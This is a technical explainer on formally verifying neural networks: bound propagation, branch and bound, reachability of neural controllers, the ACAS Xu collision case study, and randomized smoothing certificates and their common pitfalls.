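| 8 | 0.3125 |
| 16 | 0.28125 |

The alarm remains with 2, 4 and 8 pieces and disappears with 16. For an even number N of pieces, the highest bound is 0.25 + 1/(2N), so a margin m requires at least 1/(2m) pieces, which is ten for the margin of 0.05 here. Halving the margin doubles the number of pieces required. Each extra input multiplies the number of boxes, so splitting five inputs into 16 pieces each produces more than a million. If values above 0.25 are unsafe, the margin is zero and no amount of splitting removes the alarm, because 1/(2N) is always positive.

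A tool can save effort by splitting only the pieces whose bounds are too high, which here leaves 8 pieces instead of 16. Rewriting the function as 0.25 − (x − 0.5)² gives the exact range, just as the bracketed form did for the machine parts. There is no comparable shortcut for neural networks, because every input feeds many neurons whose outputs recombine later. Better methods therefore track how each intermediate quantity depends on the input.

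### Linear bounds, zonotopes and Taylor models

A very small network is enough to compare the methods. It has one input x between 0 and 1, and its output is

y = x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5).

The output y rises from 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls back to 0. Interval arithmetic puts x in [0, 1] and the ReLU in [0, 0.5], so it bounds y by [−1, 1], which is four times as wide as the true range.

The CROWN family of methods computes linear bounds by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the ReLU lies below the line u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins its values at the two ends, and above any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, z is x − 0.5, so the upper line is 0.5x. Substituting this line for the ReLU gives y ≥ x − x = 0, which is the exact minimum. Interval arithmetic gave −1 because it bounded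 the two terms separately, without accounting for their shared dependence on x.

The upper bound on y depends on the slope α. A slope of 0 gives y ≤ x and a slope of 1 gives y ≤ 1 − x, and both bounds can reach 1. A slope of 0.5 gives y ≤ 0.5, which is the exact maximum. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 verification competition, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, as Kaulen and colleagues describe.

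A **zonotope** represents each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. The input becomes x = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁. An undecided ReLU, one whose input may have either sign, adds a new unknown to cover the gap between the lines. Here the ReLU becomes 0.125 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.125ε₂. The ε₁ terms cancel on substitution, leaving y = 0.25 − 0.25ε₂, whose range is exactly [0, 0.5]. Zonotopes represent additions and rotations exactly. Two other competition entrants, CORA and PyRAT, use them.

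Taylor models put curved bounds on curved functions. *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) defines a Taylor model as a polynomial p and an interval I such that f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in the domain. An ordinary Taylor expansion fails at the corner of a ReLU, so *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses Bernstein polynomials there, built from the function's values at evenly spaced points. These polynomials never fall below the ReLU, and the gap is largest at the corner. For inputs from −1 to 1, the first-degree polynomial (z + 1)/2 is too high by at most 0.5, and the second-degree polynomial (z + 1)²/4 by at most 0.25.

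A closer fit to one neuron does not always give a closer bound on the whole computation. Wang and colleagues compare two Taylor models of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function. When they combined each model with an uncertain input, the one with the smaller error produced the larger remainder, about ±0.047 compared with about ±0.025. POLAR-Express therefore tries more than one polynomial, combines each with the input, and compares the results.

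### From a bound to a certified radius

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. To certify an input, a tool computes a lower bound on the difference between the winning class's score and each other class's score over a ball around the input. If all these bounds are positive, no input in the ball changes the answer.

Suppose the small network's classifier outputs "A" whenever y is above 0.2. At x = 0.5, the output stays the same until x has moved by 0.3, so the true distance r* is 0.3. For inputs from 0.5 − r to 0.5 + r, interval bounds give y ≥ 0.5 − 3r, which certifies any radius below 0.1. Linear bounds give y ≥ 0.5 − r, which certifies any radius below 0.3. The network and input are the same in both cases, so a small certified radius may reflect crude bounds rather than a fragile classifier.

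In practice, a tool tries a radius, then enlarges it if the proof succeeds and shrinks it if the proof fails. An attack, which searches for a nearby input with a different answer, gives an upper bound on r* if it finds one. Neither method measures how well these distances match the changes that real inputs undergo.

### Removing false alarms by branch and bound

Suppose now that outputs above 0.6 are unsafe, and that the tool has used the slope α = 0. Its upper bound is 1, so it raises a false alarm. Branch and bound divides the problem by the sign of the ReLU's input:

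- If x is at most 0.5, the ReLU outputs zero and y = x, which is at most 0.5.
- If x is at least 0.5, the ReLU passes its input on and y = 1 − x, which is again at most 0.5.

Both branches are safe, so the alarm was false. If a branch still looks unsafe, the tool splits on another neuron. Once it has fixed every sign, the network is a linear function within that branch, and linear programming finds either a proof or a real counterexample. Unlike splitting the input range of x(1 − x), this search must therefore end even when the margin is zero, provided the arithmetic is exact.

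The number of branches can double with every undecided neuron, so thirty undecided neurons can produce more than a billion. The tool rarely visits them all, because it stops exploring a branch as soon as the bound there is good enough. It has to go much deeper when the margin is narrow than when it is wide. For networks with few inputs, splitting the inputs often takes less computation. PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

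Two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify, because one may have more undecided neurons. A method called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that more of its neurons are undecided, without changing the function it computes. The best tool in the competition solved 171 of 220 instances on a benchmark of original and rewritten networks.

### What the 2025 competition shows about scale

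Seven tools competed on 25 benchmarks in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on a design that combines linear bounds, computed on graphics processors, with branch and bound. In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 instances, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples. The 124 instances it did not solve all involved image classifiers.

This table gives its results on six of the benchmarks, the last two from a secondary track:

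| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 129 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 200 | 175 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 125 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

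Tools have improved greatly on the older problems. Verifying the ACAS Xu networks originally took from seconds to days per instance, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool solved every instance on VGG-16, the largest network, but left 75 unsolved on transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Some of the VGG-16 instances let only a single pixel change, while the transformer instances let every colour value of every pixel change by 1/255. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

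For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers, the team that proposed the benchmarks removed instances that simple linear bounds could already prove, so the solved fractions come from a harder set than a random sample of images. The entries also need careful reading, because on CIFAR-100 the tool NNV reported 190 proofs out of 200 although α,β-CROWN had counterexamples to 29 instances, and part of NNV's entry offered only probabilistic guarantees.

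### How bounds grow when a controller runs in a loop

These instances all concern a single pass through a network. A controller runs repeatedly, and each command changes the state the network receives next. The bound after one step becomes the starting set for the next, so any excess in the bound carries over.

Take a square centred on the origin and rotate it by 45° at every step. After the first step, the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square. If a tool replaces the rotated set with such a box after every step, the width grows by a factor of √2 each time. After 20 steps the box is 1,024 times as wide as the original square, although the true set has not grown. Researchers call this the wrapping effect. If the tool instead combines the 20 rotations and draws a box only at the end, the box is no wider than the original square, because 20 turns of 45° make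 two and a half full turns and bring the square back onto itself.

Losing the link between the state and the command has a similar effect. Suppose a controller reads x and issues the command u = −0.5x, and the next state is x + u. The state halves at every step. From a starting range of [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives [−0.5, 0.5] for u and [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state, so the bound grows by half at every step. After ten steps the true range is about ±0.001 and the bound is about ±58. The range for u was exact in the first step, so a better network verifier would not have helped. The bound grew because the tool did not track that u is negative whenever x is positive.

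Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, describe the same pattern in real tools. When a tool that tightly bounds the controller is combined with one that tightly bounds the plant (the physical process under control), the combined bounds become loose after a few steps.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect on 30 control tasks, including cruise control, spacecraft docking and quadrotor flight. They connected α,β-CROWN to Flow*, an established tool for differential equations, and passed ranges back and forth. This combination proved or disproved the required property on only 2 of the 30 tasks. POLAR-Express, which carries Taylor models through both the network and the plant, settled all 30. On cruise control it took under 3 seconds, while the combination ran for half an hour without an answer, partly because large sets take longer to process.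 Wang and colleagues developed POLAR-Express and chose the settings for the other tools, so the exact ranking deserves some caution. Still, α,β-CROWN won the 2025 competition, which suggests that the weakness lay in how the tools exchanged information.

The remainder interval of a Taylor model can also grow quickly. In *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022) used POLAR, the predecessor of POLAR-Express, to follow a two-variable system from a starting square 0.2 wide. The remainder interval for the network was ±0.98 at the third step and ±4.47 at the fourth. The remainder for the plant grew only from ±0.17 to ±0.46, so most of the excess came from the network.

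### Keeping bounds tight over many steps

One remedy is to keep the dependence between steps for longer. OVERT can represent several steps as one set of constraints and compute a box only at the end. This gives much tighter sets, but each additional step adds about as many constraints as the one before, so long runs become impractical. Sidrane and colleagues compromise by computing a new box only after chosen steps, such as 5, 15 and 20. Each box discards some information but keeps the next problem small.

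Another remedy is to split the starting set. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, prove a limit on how far interval bounds can drift from a real trajectory. Without disturbances, the error after time t is at most

e^(ct)·w + ℓ·(e^(ct) − 1)/c · η.

Here w is the initial error (which depends on the width of the starting box), η is the error in the network bounds, and ℓ measures how strongly the command affects the system. The rate c describes how fast the bounds expand or contract. Over three seconds, the initial error grows by a factor of about 20 if c is 1 per second and shrinks to about a twentieth if c is −1 per second. A system can settle down while its bounds expand, as the halving example showed, so a stable controller does not guarantee a negative c.

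In the formula, smaller boxes reduce w and tighter network bounds reduce η, but both take computing time. The algorithm of Harapanahalli and colleagues estimates how fast each box is growing and splits those that would become too wide. They tested it on a vehicle with four state variables over 1.25 seconds. Splitting everything at the start gave a final box with a volume of 1.99, while splitting where the bounds grew fastest gave 1.69 in slightly less time. Recomputing the network bounds after a second round of splits reduced the volume to 0.79 but doubled the running time. On this example, tighter network bounds mattered more than the choice of where to split. Each split halves the range of every variable, so one box becomes 16 with four variables and 4,096 with twelve.

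Zhang and colleagues treat the state at a given time as one function of the starting state, so they do not pass sets from step to step. They bound this function using its Lipschitz constant K, a limit on how much the output changes per unit change in the input. Suppose two starting positions 0.1 apart lead to final positions of 3.0 and 3.2, and K is 4. Any start between them must then lead to a final position between 2.9 and 3.3. If this range is too wide, the tool runs another simulation from a start between the two points. No error accumulates between steps, and the tool does not need access to the network's internals. But the value of K that their theorem provides grows exponentially with time, and the algorithm uses local estimates of K to speed up its search. An estimate that is too low would make the bound invalid.

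Designers can also make the controller easier to verify. Tian and colleagues place an extra layer in front of the network that divides the state space into a grid and passes on only the cell containing the current state, so the network gives a single command for each cell. To find every command that a set of states can produce, the tool runs the network once for each cell the set touches, and the network adds no error of its own. The method works for networks of any size or type, but the number of cells rises quickly with the number of state variables, and two almost equal states on either side of a cell boundary can get different commands. Tian and colleagues report that controllers trained this way performed about as well as ordinary ones. The proof applies only if the deployed controller includes the extra layer.

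### Testing an alarm

When a tool raises an alarm and returns a starting state, the engineer first simulates the exact model from that state. If the simulation enters the unsafe set, the violation is real and the design has to change. If it stays safe, this counterexample was spurious, but another starting state may still lead to a violation, so the engineer refines the analysis and runs it again.

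Many outer-bound tools return only a region of overlap, with no starting state to replay. In that case, it helps to simulate a few hundred trajectories from different starting states and compare them with the bound at each step. A good place to refine is the step where the bound becomes much wider than the spread of the simulations, which was the third step in the example of Tian and colleagues. This can be done by splitting the set there or keeping the dependence across that step. The comparison only guides the search, since even a wide gap could contain a rare real trajectory.

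Refinement ends when the tool finds a proof, confirms a violation or exhausts its budget. In the last case, the correct result is "unknown". Recording the smallest pieces the tool tried is still useful, because their size gives a rough idea of how narrow the margin may be.

### Collision avoidance: a safe-looking network in an unsafe loop

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. Its designers first computed the advice as a very large table, which researchers compressed by a factor of 1,000 into 45 small neural networks. Every second, one of these networks recommends a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn.

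These are the networks on which three tools solved every competition instance. A typical property is that the network commands a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Proving a property like this about a single decision doesn't show that a sequence of decisions keeps the aircraft apart, which also depends on how fast they fly and how quickly they can turn.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the whole loop under assumptions that favor the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each command immediately. They counted a collision whenever the two aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation left.

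To make the problem finite, Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. They worked backwards from the collisions, which they divided into about 1.27 million cases. For each case, they computed exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept only the states in which a network would have given the required command. They repeated this until no states were left or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the range at which the system becomes active. A chain of states that reaches this distance is a complete path from a permitted start to a collision.

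The search usually found such a path in less than a minute. The path belonged to the rounded system, so it could have been a false alarm. Bak and Tran replayed the starting states on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, a fast intruder approaches from behind while the aircraft is already moving out of its path. The system commands a turn that brings the aircraft back in front of the intruder, causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened.

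Random testing would probably have missed the more extreme cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude, which averaged about 17 collisions each. In all of those collisions, the system's own aircraft was flying slower than 453 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, most batches contained no collisions. The fastest collision in those simulations was at 343 feet per second, and the search found one at 964.

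Since many of the failures involved a slow aircraft, Bak and Tran limited its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They then proved the rounded system safe by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof considers the distance between the aircraft only once per second. It also does not extend to the original networks, because rounding can replace one command with another. The rounded system is therefore not guaranteed to include everything the original could do, and the original could still collide where the rounded one does not. Bak and Tran suggest that a system with the rounding step built in could be attractive for certification. Their proof would apply directly to such a system.

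## Issuing and reading a certificate for a noise-averaged classifier

Like Bak and Tran's built-in rounding step, randomized smoothing changes the system so that the proof applies to it directly. The proof requires no access to the network's internals, so it works for networks of any size and design.

The smoothed classifier g returns the class that the base classifier f gives most often to noisy copies of the input x. With Gaussian noise added to every coordinate, this means

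g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. For an image, the coordinates are the colour values of its pixels, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1.

### The theorem

Let p_A be the probability that f gives the winning class A to a noisy copy of x, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g returns A at every point whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

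R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The theorem still holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B.

If σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the runner-up's probability p_B is at most 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28, R ≈ 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. If p_B is at most 0.05, R rises to 0.73. Many implementations bound p_B only by 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

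More noise does not always give a larger radius, because it also makes the image harder to recognise. If raising σ from 0.5 to 1 reduces p_A from 0.9 to 0.7, R falls from 0.64 to 0.52.

### Why the worst case is a flat boundary

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B. Suppose an attacker moves x by δ. The noisy copies now come from the same bell-shaped cloud, centred on x + δ, and g still answers A if f gives A to more than half of them. We know only that f gives A to at least a share p_A of the original cloud, so we look for the base classifier that fits this fact and gives A to the smallest share of the shifted cloud.

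The worst base classifier should give B to the points that become relatively more likely after the move. The ratio of the new density to the old one rises steadily in the direction of δ, so these are the points furthest along δ. Its boundary is therefore flat and perpendicular to δ, with A on the near side and B on the far side. This is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing.

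The boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. After the move, A's share of the cloud is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example with p_A = 0.9, the worst-case share falls to 75% after a move of 0.3, to 53% after 0.6, and to 50% at 0.64.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius is tight. For any move longer than R, some base classifier has the same p_A and p_B at x, but its smoothed version gives a different answer after the move. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires knowing more about f than these two probabilities.

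### From noisy copies to a certificate

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it by sampling:

1. Run a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, through f. The most frequent class becomes the candidate A.
2. Run a fresh and much larger set, such as 100,000 copies, and count how often f returns A.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A from this count. The bound is too high with a probability of at most α, typically 0.001.
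4. If the bound is above one half, return A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The second set has to be fresh because a class that led the first count may have done so partly by luck, and reusing that count would bias the bound.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and 90% of the copies agree. With 100,000 copies, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63, close to the ideal 0.64. With 100 copies, the bound is 0.775 and the radius is 0.38.

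Even complete agreement does not prove that p_A is 1. A class with probability p wins all n draws with probability pⁿ, so the lower bound after n unanimous draws is α^(1/n). This limits the radius whatever the classifier is like:

| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on p_A | Radius at σ = 0.5, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
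| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

A classifier that always returns the same class has an infinite true radius, but 100,000 samples certify a radius of only 1.91. Taking ten times as many samples increases the certified radius by about 0.27.

Certifying one photograph with 100,000 noisy copies took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds in 2019. Predicting its class without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. The prediction procedure returns the leading class only if its lead over the second is too large to be chance, and otherwise abstains. It abstained on 12% of photographs when it used 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

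An attacker can exploit these abstentions. Inside the certified radius g cannot change its answer, but class A's lead may shrink to almost nothing, and the prediction procedure then abstains most of the time. A system that must also give an answer needs a certificate for the size of the lead. With p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the formula for A's share shows that it stays above 60% out to a distance of 0.51 and above 50% out to 0.64.

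### What an error rate of 0.001 allows

At α = 0.001, each run has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which g changes its answer. Over a million inputs, that allows up to 1,000 false certificates on average. If the procedure abstains on 400,000 of the inputs, all the false certificates are among the 600,000 it issues, so as many as one in 600 of the issued certificates may be false.

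Lowering α from 0.001 to one in a billion reduces the largest possible radius for 100,000 copies only from 1.91 to 1.77, and the chance of even one false certificate in a million is then at most 0.001. But if an engineer certifies the same input 100 times at α = 0.001 and reports the largest radius, the error rate may be almost 10%.

The error rate also needs care when the formula uses a separate estimate for the runner-up. A separate estimate can help when no class has a majority. If p_A is 0.45 and no other class exceeds 0.2, the simplified formula gives no certificate, while the full one gives R = 0.18 at σ = 0.5. But any class could be the runner-up, so the bounds for all of them must hold at once. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, therefore divide α by the number of classes and show that some earlier papers were wrong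 to divide it by two. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.001, each bound gets an error rate of one in a million. This loosens the bounds, which Delattre and colleagues partly offset by grouping unlikely classes together, usually leaving three to five groups.

### How discarding samples produces false certificates

Some systems discard the noisy copies on which the base classifier is unsure and count votes only among the rest. Suppose the system keeps 1,000 of 10,000 copies, and 900 of those get class A. The share of kept copies in class A is 0.9, which gives an apparent radius of 0.64, but only 9% of all copies were both kept and given class A. The theorem limits how quickly the probability of a fixed event can change as the cloud moves. It does not apply to a share of the kept copies, because the number kept changes too.

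*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) uses a one-dimensional example to show the error in leaving discarded copies out of the total. With σ = 1, a filter keeps only noisy copies below −1, which get class 0, and those above 1, which get class 1. At the input −0.1, class 0 has 57.6% of the kept copies, so the formula gives a radius of 0.19. By symmetry, however, the answer changes at zero, only 0.1 away. If the discarded copies stay in the total, class 0 has Φ(−0.9) ≈ 18.4% and class 1 has Φ(−1.1) ≈ 13.6%, and the formula gives the exact distance, ½(−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1.

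The same mistake affected a released image classifier from a system called AuditVotes, which discards copies with a confidence of 0.9 or less. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, its calculation gave a correct label and a radius above 0.5 for 60% of the test images. The valid calculation gives 32% with the filter and 39% without it, so the filter appeared to increase robustness but reduced the share of images that can be certified. Khilji and colleagues also searched around 128 images chosen in advance, and for 12 of them found a point inside the claimed radius where the filtered classifier gives another label.

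The fix is to divide by the total number of copies, including the discarded ones, which takes no extra computation. Dividing by the number of copies kept is safe if the filter keeps a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A confidence threshold on a neural network is not guaranteed to keep a convex region.

### The guarantee covers g and not f

A certificate for g implies almost nothing about f at the input itself. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so noise with σ = 0.5 moves a copy by about 0.5 × √150,528 ≈ 194. That is about a hundred times the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify. In practice, none of the copies lands inside the certified ball, so f could misclassify every image in that ball without changing the counts.

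A company that certifies g and then deploys f to save computing time therefore has no guarantee about f. Changing σ, changing the filter or retraining the network produces a new smoothed classifier, which needs its own certificates. As with any certified radius, the certified answer may be wrong.

A deployed system may receive an input that an attacker has already altered. If the certificate at the received input has radius R and the attacker moved the original by less than R, the original lies inside the certified ball, so g would have given it the same answer. Relying on this guarantee requires computing a certificate for each received input. Certificates computed beforehand on a test set only show how often such protection is available on similar data.

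Methods for regression, where the output is a number such as a steering angle, have mixed up the two models more directly. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, point out that earlier certificates kept the smoothed output close to the base model's output, although the smoothed model is the one in use. They instead bound how far the smoothed output can move from its own value. If the base model's outputs under noise have variance C, the smoothed output stays within e of its original value out to the radius

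R = σ√(ln(1 + e²/C)).

For a standard deviation of 5 degrees, a tolerance of 10 degrees and σ = 0.5, the radius R is about 0.63. Measuring how steeply the smoothed output changes at the input gives a larger radius.

### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2026

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least r. The usual large test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on it at radius 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3. They trained the base classifier on noisy images because a classifier trained only on clean images recognises noisy ones poorly.

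Later methods remove the noise first. In diffusion-denoised smoothing, an image generator's denoising network cleans each noisy copy in a single step, and an ordinary pretrained classifier labels the result. The denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier, so the theorem applies unchanged. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, report these certified accuracies on ImageNet, using 10,000 copies per image:

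| Radius | Denoised, σ = 0.5 | Denoised, σ = 1 | Dual smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.4% | 56.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.5 | 64.4% | 47.8% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 52.4% | 37.4% | 48.0% |
| 1.5 | 34.8% | 29.4% | 33.6% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 24.0% | 17.0% |

The zero comes from the sampling limit, which is 1.60 for 10,000 copies at σ = 0.5. Smoothing also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) gives an accuracy of 88.6% for the type of pretrained classifier used here and 74.4% after smoothing.

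Dual smoothing chooses the noise level σ for each input. The theorem assumes two noise distributions of equal width, so it fails if σ changes somewhere inside the certified ball. Sun and colleagues therefore also smooth and certify the network that chooses σ. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two error rates add. Dual smoothing beats the previous input-dependent method at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, but in the paper's table a fixed σ of 0.5 does better than both at those radii. At radius 2, dual smoothing beats a fixed σ of 0.5 but does worse than a fixed σ of 1.

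Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show that denoising leaves an error in the image equal to σ times the mistake in the denoiser's estimate of the noise. They train the classifier on the mistakes that most degrade its predictions, and report higher certified accuracy on ImageNet and two smaller datasets.

Some networks can be certified without sampling. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents networks with one to two billion parameters whose output never changes by more than the input does. The winning score's lead over the runner-up then gives a certified radius in a single pass, and the guarantee is deterministic and covers the network itself. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) lists 41.2% certified accuracy for LipNeXt at radius 0.14, against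 56.1% for a much smaller smoothed network.

Differences of a few points between papers mean little. Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested a diffusion denoiser with the same type of classifier, σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies, and got 51.6% at radius 0.5, compared with the 64.4% that Sun and colleagues report.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up and higher certified accuracy from passing the noise through a locally linearized model instead of the network. The smoothing theorem needs a valid lower bound on p_A for the real base classifier. A linear approximation provides one only if its error is also bounded, so a reader needs to find that error bound before treating the radii as certificates.

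### Why the average certified radius misleads

Many papers summarise a classifier by its average certified radius, the mean over a test set with wrong answers counted as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a classifier that always returns the same class can score arbitrarily high, given enough samples. Its answer never changes, so its radii are limited only by sampling.

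They compare two classifiers on a test set with two equally common classes, at σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One always returns the same class and is right half the time. The other is right on every input with p_A = 0.9. The ranking depends on the number of samples:

| Samples | Constant classifier | Classifier with p_A = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

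Beyond 200 samples, the constant classifier always wins.

This happens because Φ⁻¹ rises very steeply near 1. At σ = 1 and 100,000 samples, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.0. Raising p_A from 0 to 0.76 on a hard input adds about the same amount to the total. An input with p_A below one half adds nothing to the total, and neither does a small improvement to it.

Training methods have followed this incentive. Sun and colleagues found ten conference papers from 2020 to 2024 that trained or adapted their own models and claimed the best results, and seven of them based the claim on the average radius alone. To test how much of the progress came from easy inputs, they deliberately neglected the hard ones. They dropped training images with a low p_A, sampled easy images more often, and searched for noise that could still fool the network on those. This gave the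 highest average radius on CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.5, their method compares with plain training on noisy images and with CAT-RS, the best earlier method, as follows:

| Training | Average radius | Accuracy at 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Hard inputs neglected | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

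The newer methods do better at large radii, so either is a better choice for someone who needs a radius of 1.5. But the average doesn't show the nine-point loss at radius zero. In a face recognition system, that loss could consistently affect the same people.

Sun and colleagues propose two replacements. When the sample budget and error rate are fixed, they recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all values of σ. When budgets vary, they recommend reporting the distribution of p_A over the test set, estimated with many samples, such as 100,000. One model is better than another if, for every p from 0.5 to 1, a larger share of its inputs has p_A of at least p. In the two-class example, neither model is better by this standard. Half of the constant classifier's inputs meet every threshold p, while all of the other model's inputs meet thresholds up to 0.9 and none meet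 higher ones.

### Certified radii and successful attacks

Attacks on a smoothed classifier give an upper limit on its true radius, and this limit is often far above the certified radius. Part of the gap comes from sampling. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* reports accuracy under attack up to 30 points above certified accuracy.

The certificates in this 2026 paper used only 200 noisy copies of each input, which keeps every certified radius small. The attacks were designed against a different model, so stronger attacks might also narrow the gap by succeeding with smaller perturbations.

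Another part of the gap would remain with unlimited samples, because the certified radius must hold for every base classifier with the same p_A, including the worst one. Suppose that f has one input and gives class A within 0.82 of x and class B everywhere else. With σ = 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and the certified radius is 0.64, but the true radius of g is about 0.82. The certified radius is smaller because it must also hold when all of B's 10% lies on one side of x, whereas here it is split between the two sides.

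The loss can grow with the number of dimensions. In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) compare the usual certificate for noise spread evenly over a ball with the best bound that full knowledge of f would allow. For a boundary shaped like a very narrow cone, the usual certificate becomes useless as the dimension grows, even though the classification task is trivial. In their tests on CIFAR-10 classifiers, the usual certificate fell short of the best bound on nearly half of the correctly classified images. Probing f with several kinds of noise would give better certificates without changing g, but the number of noise distributions their general construction needs grows exponentially with the dimension.

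A limit on how quickly the output of the base classifier f can change near the input would also help, because Delattre and colleagues derive a larger radius from it. For one network trained on noisy images, a search found a local rate of change of about 19, while the guaranteed limit from multiplying the layers' limits was about 10 billion. Using the value from the search brings the computed radii closer to the attack results, which explains part of the gap. That value cannot support a certificate, because the search may have missed a point where the output changes faster.

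### Cheaper guarantees that hold on average

Running thousands of copies for every input takes too much computation for many services. Zargarbashi and colleagues propose replacing most of this work with a quick check and limiting how often the check is wrong. Their guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over future inputs. With a tolerance of 5%, the check approves an answer that an attacker has changed for at most 5% of all inputs on average.

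The check adds noise to the input once, runs the base classifier, and approves the input if the score is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the engineer collects a few hundred unlabelled inputs and runs the full smoothing certificate on each. An approval is false if the input fails the full certificate, so the engineer chooses the lowest threshold at which the check rarely approves such inputs.

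The calibration uses unaltered inputs, so the target error rate must be stricter than 5% to allow for an attacker's changes. The smoothing formula sets it at Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). At σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% for r = 0.14, 0.4% for r = 0.5 and 0.08% for r = 0.75. The basic method needs about 1,200 calibration inputs to reach 0.08%, because with only 500 its estimate of the error rate is never below 1/501, or about 0.2%.

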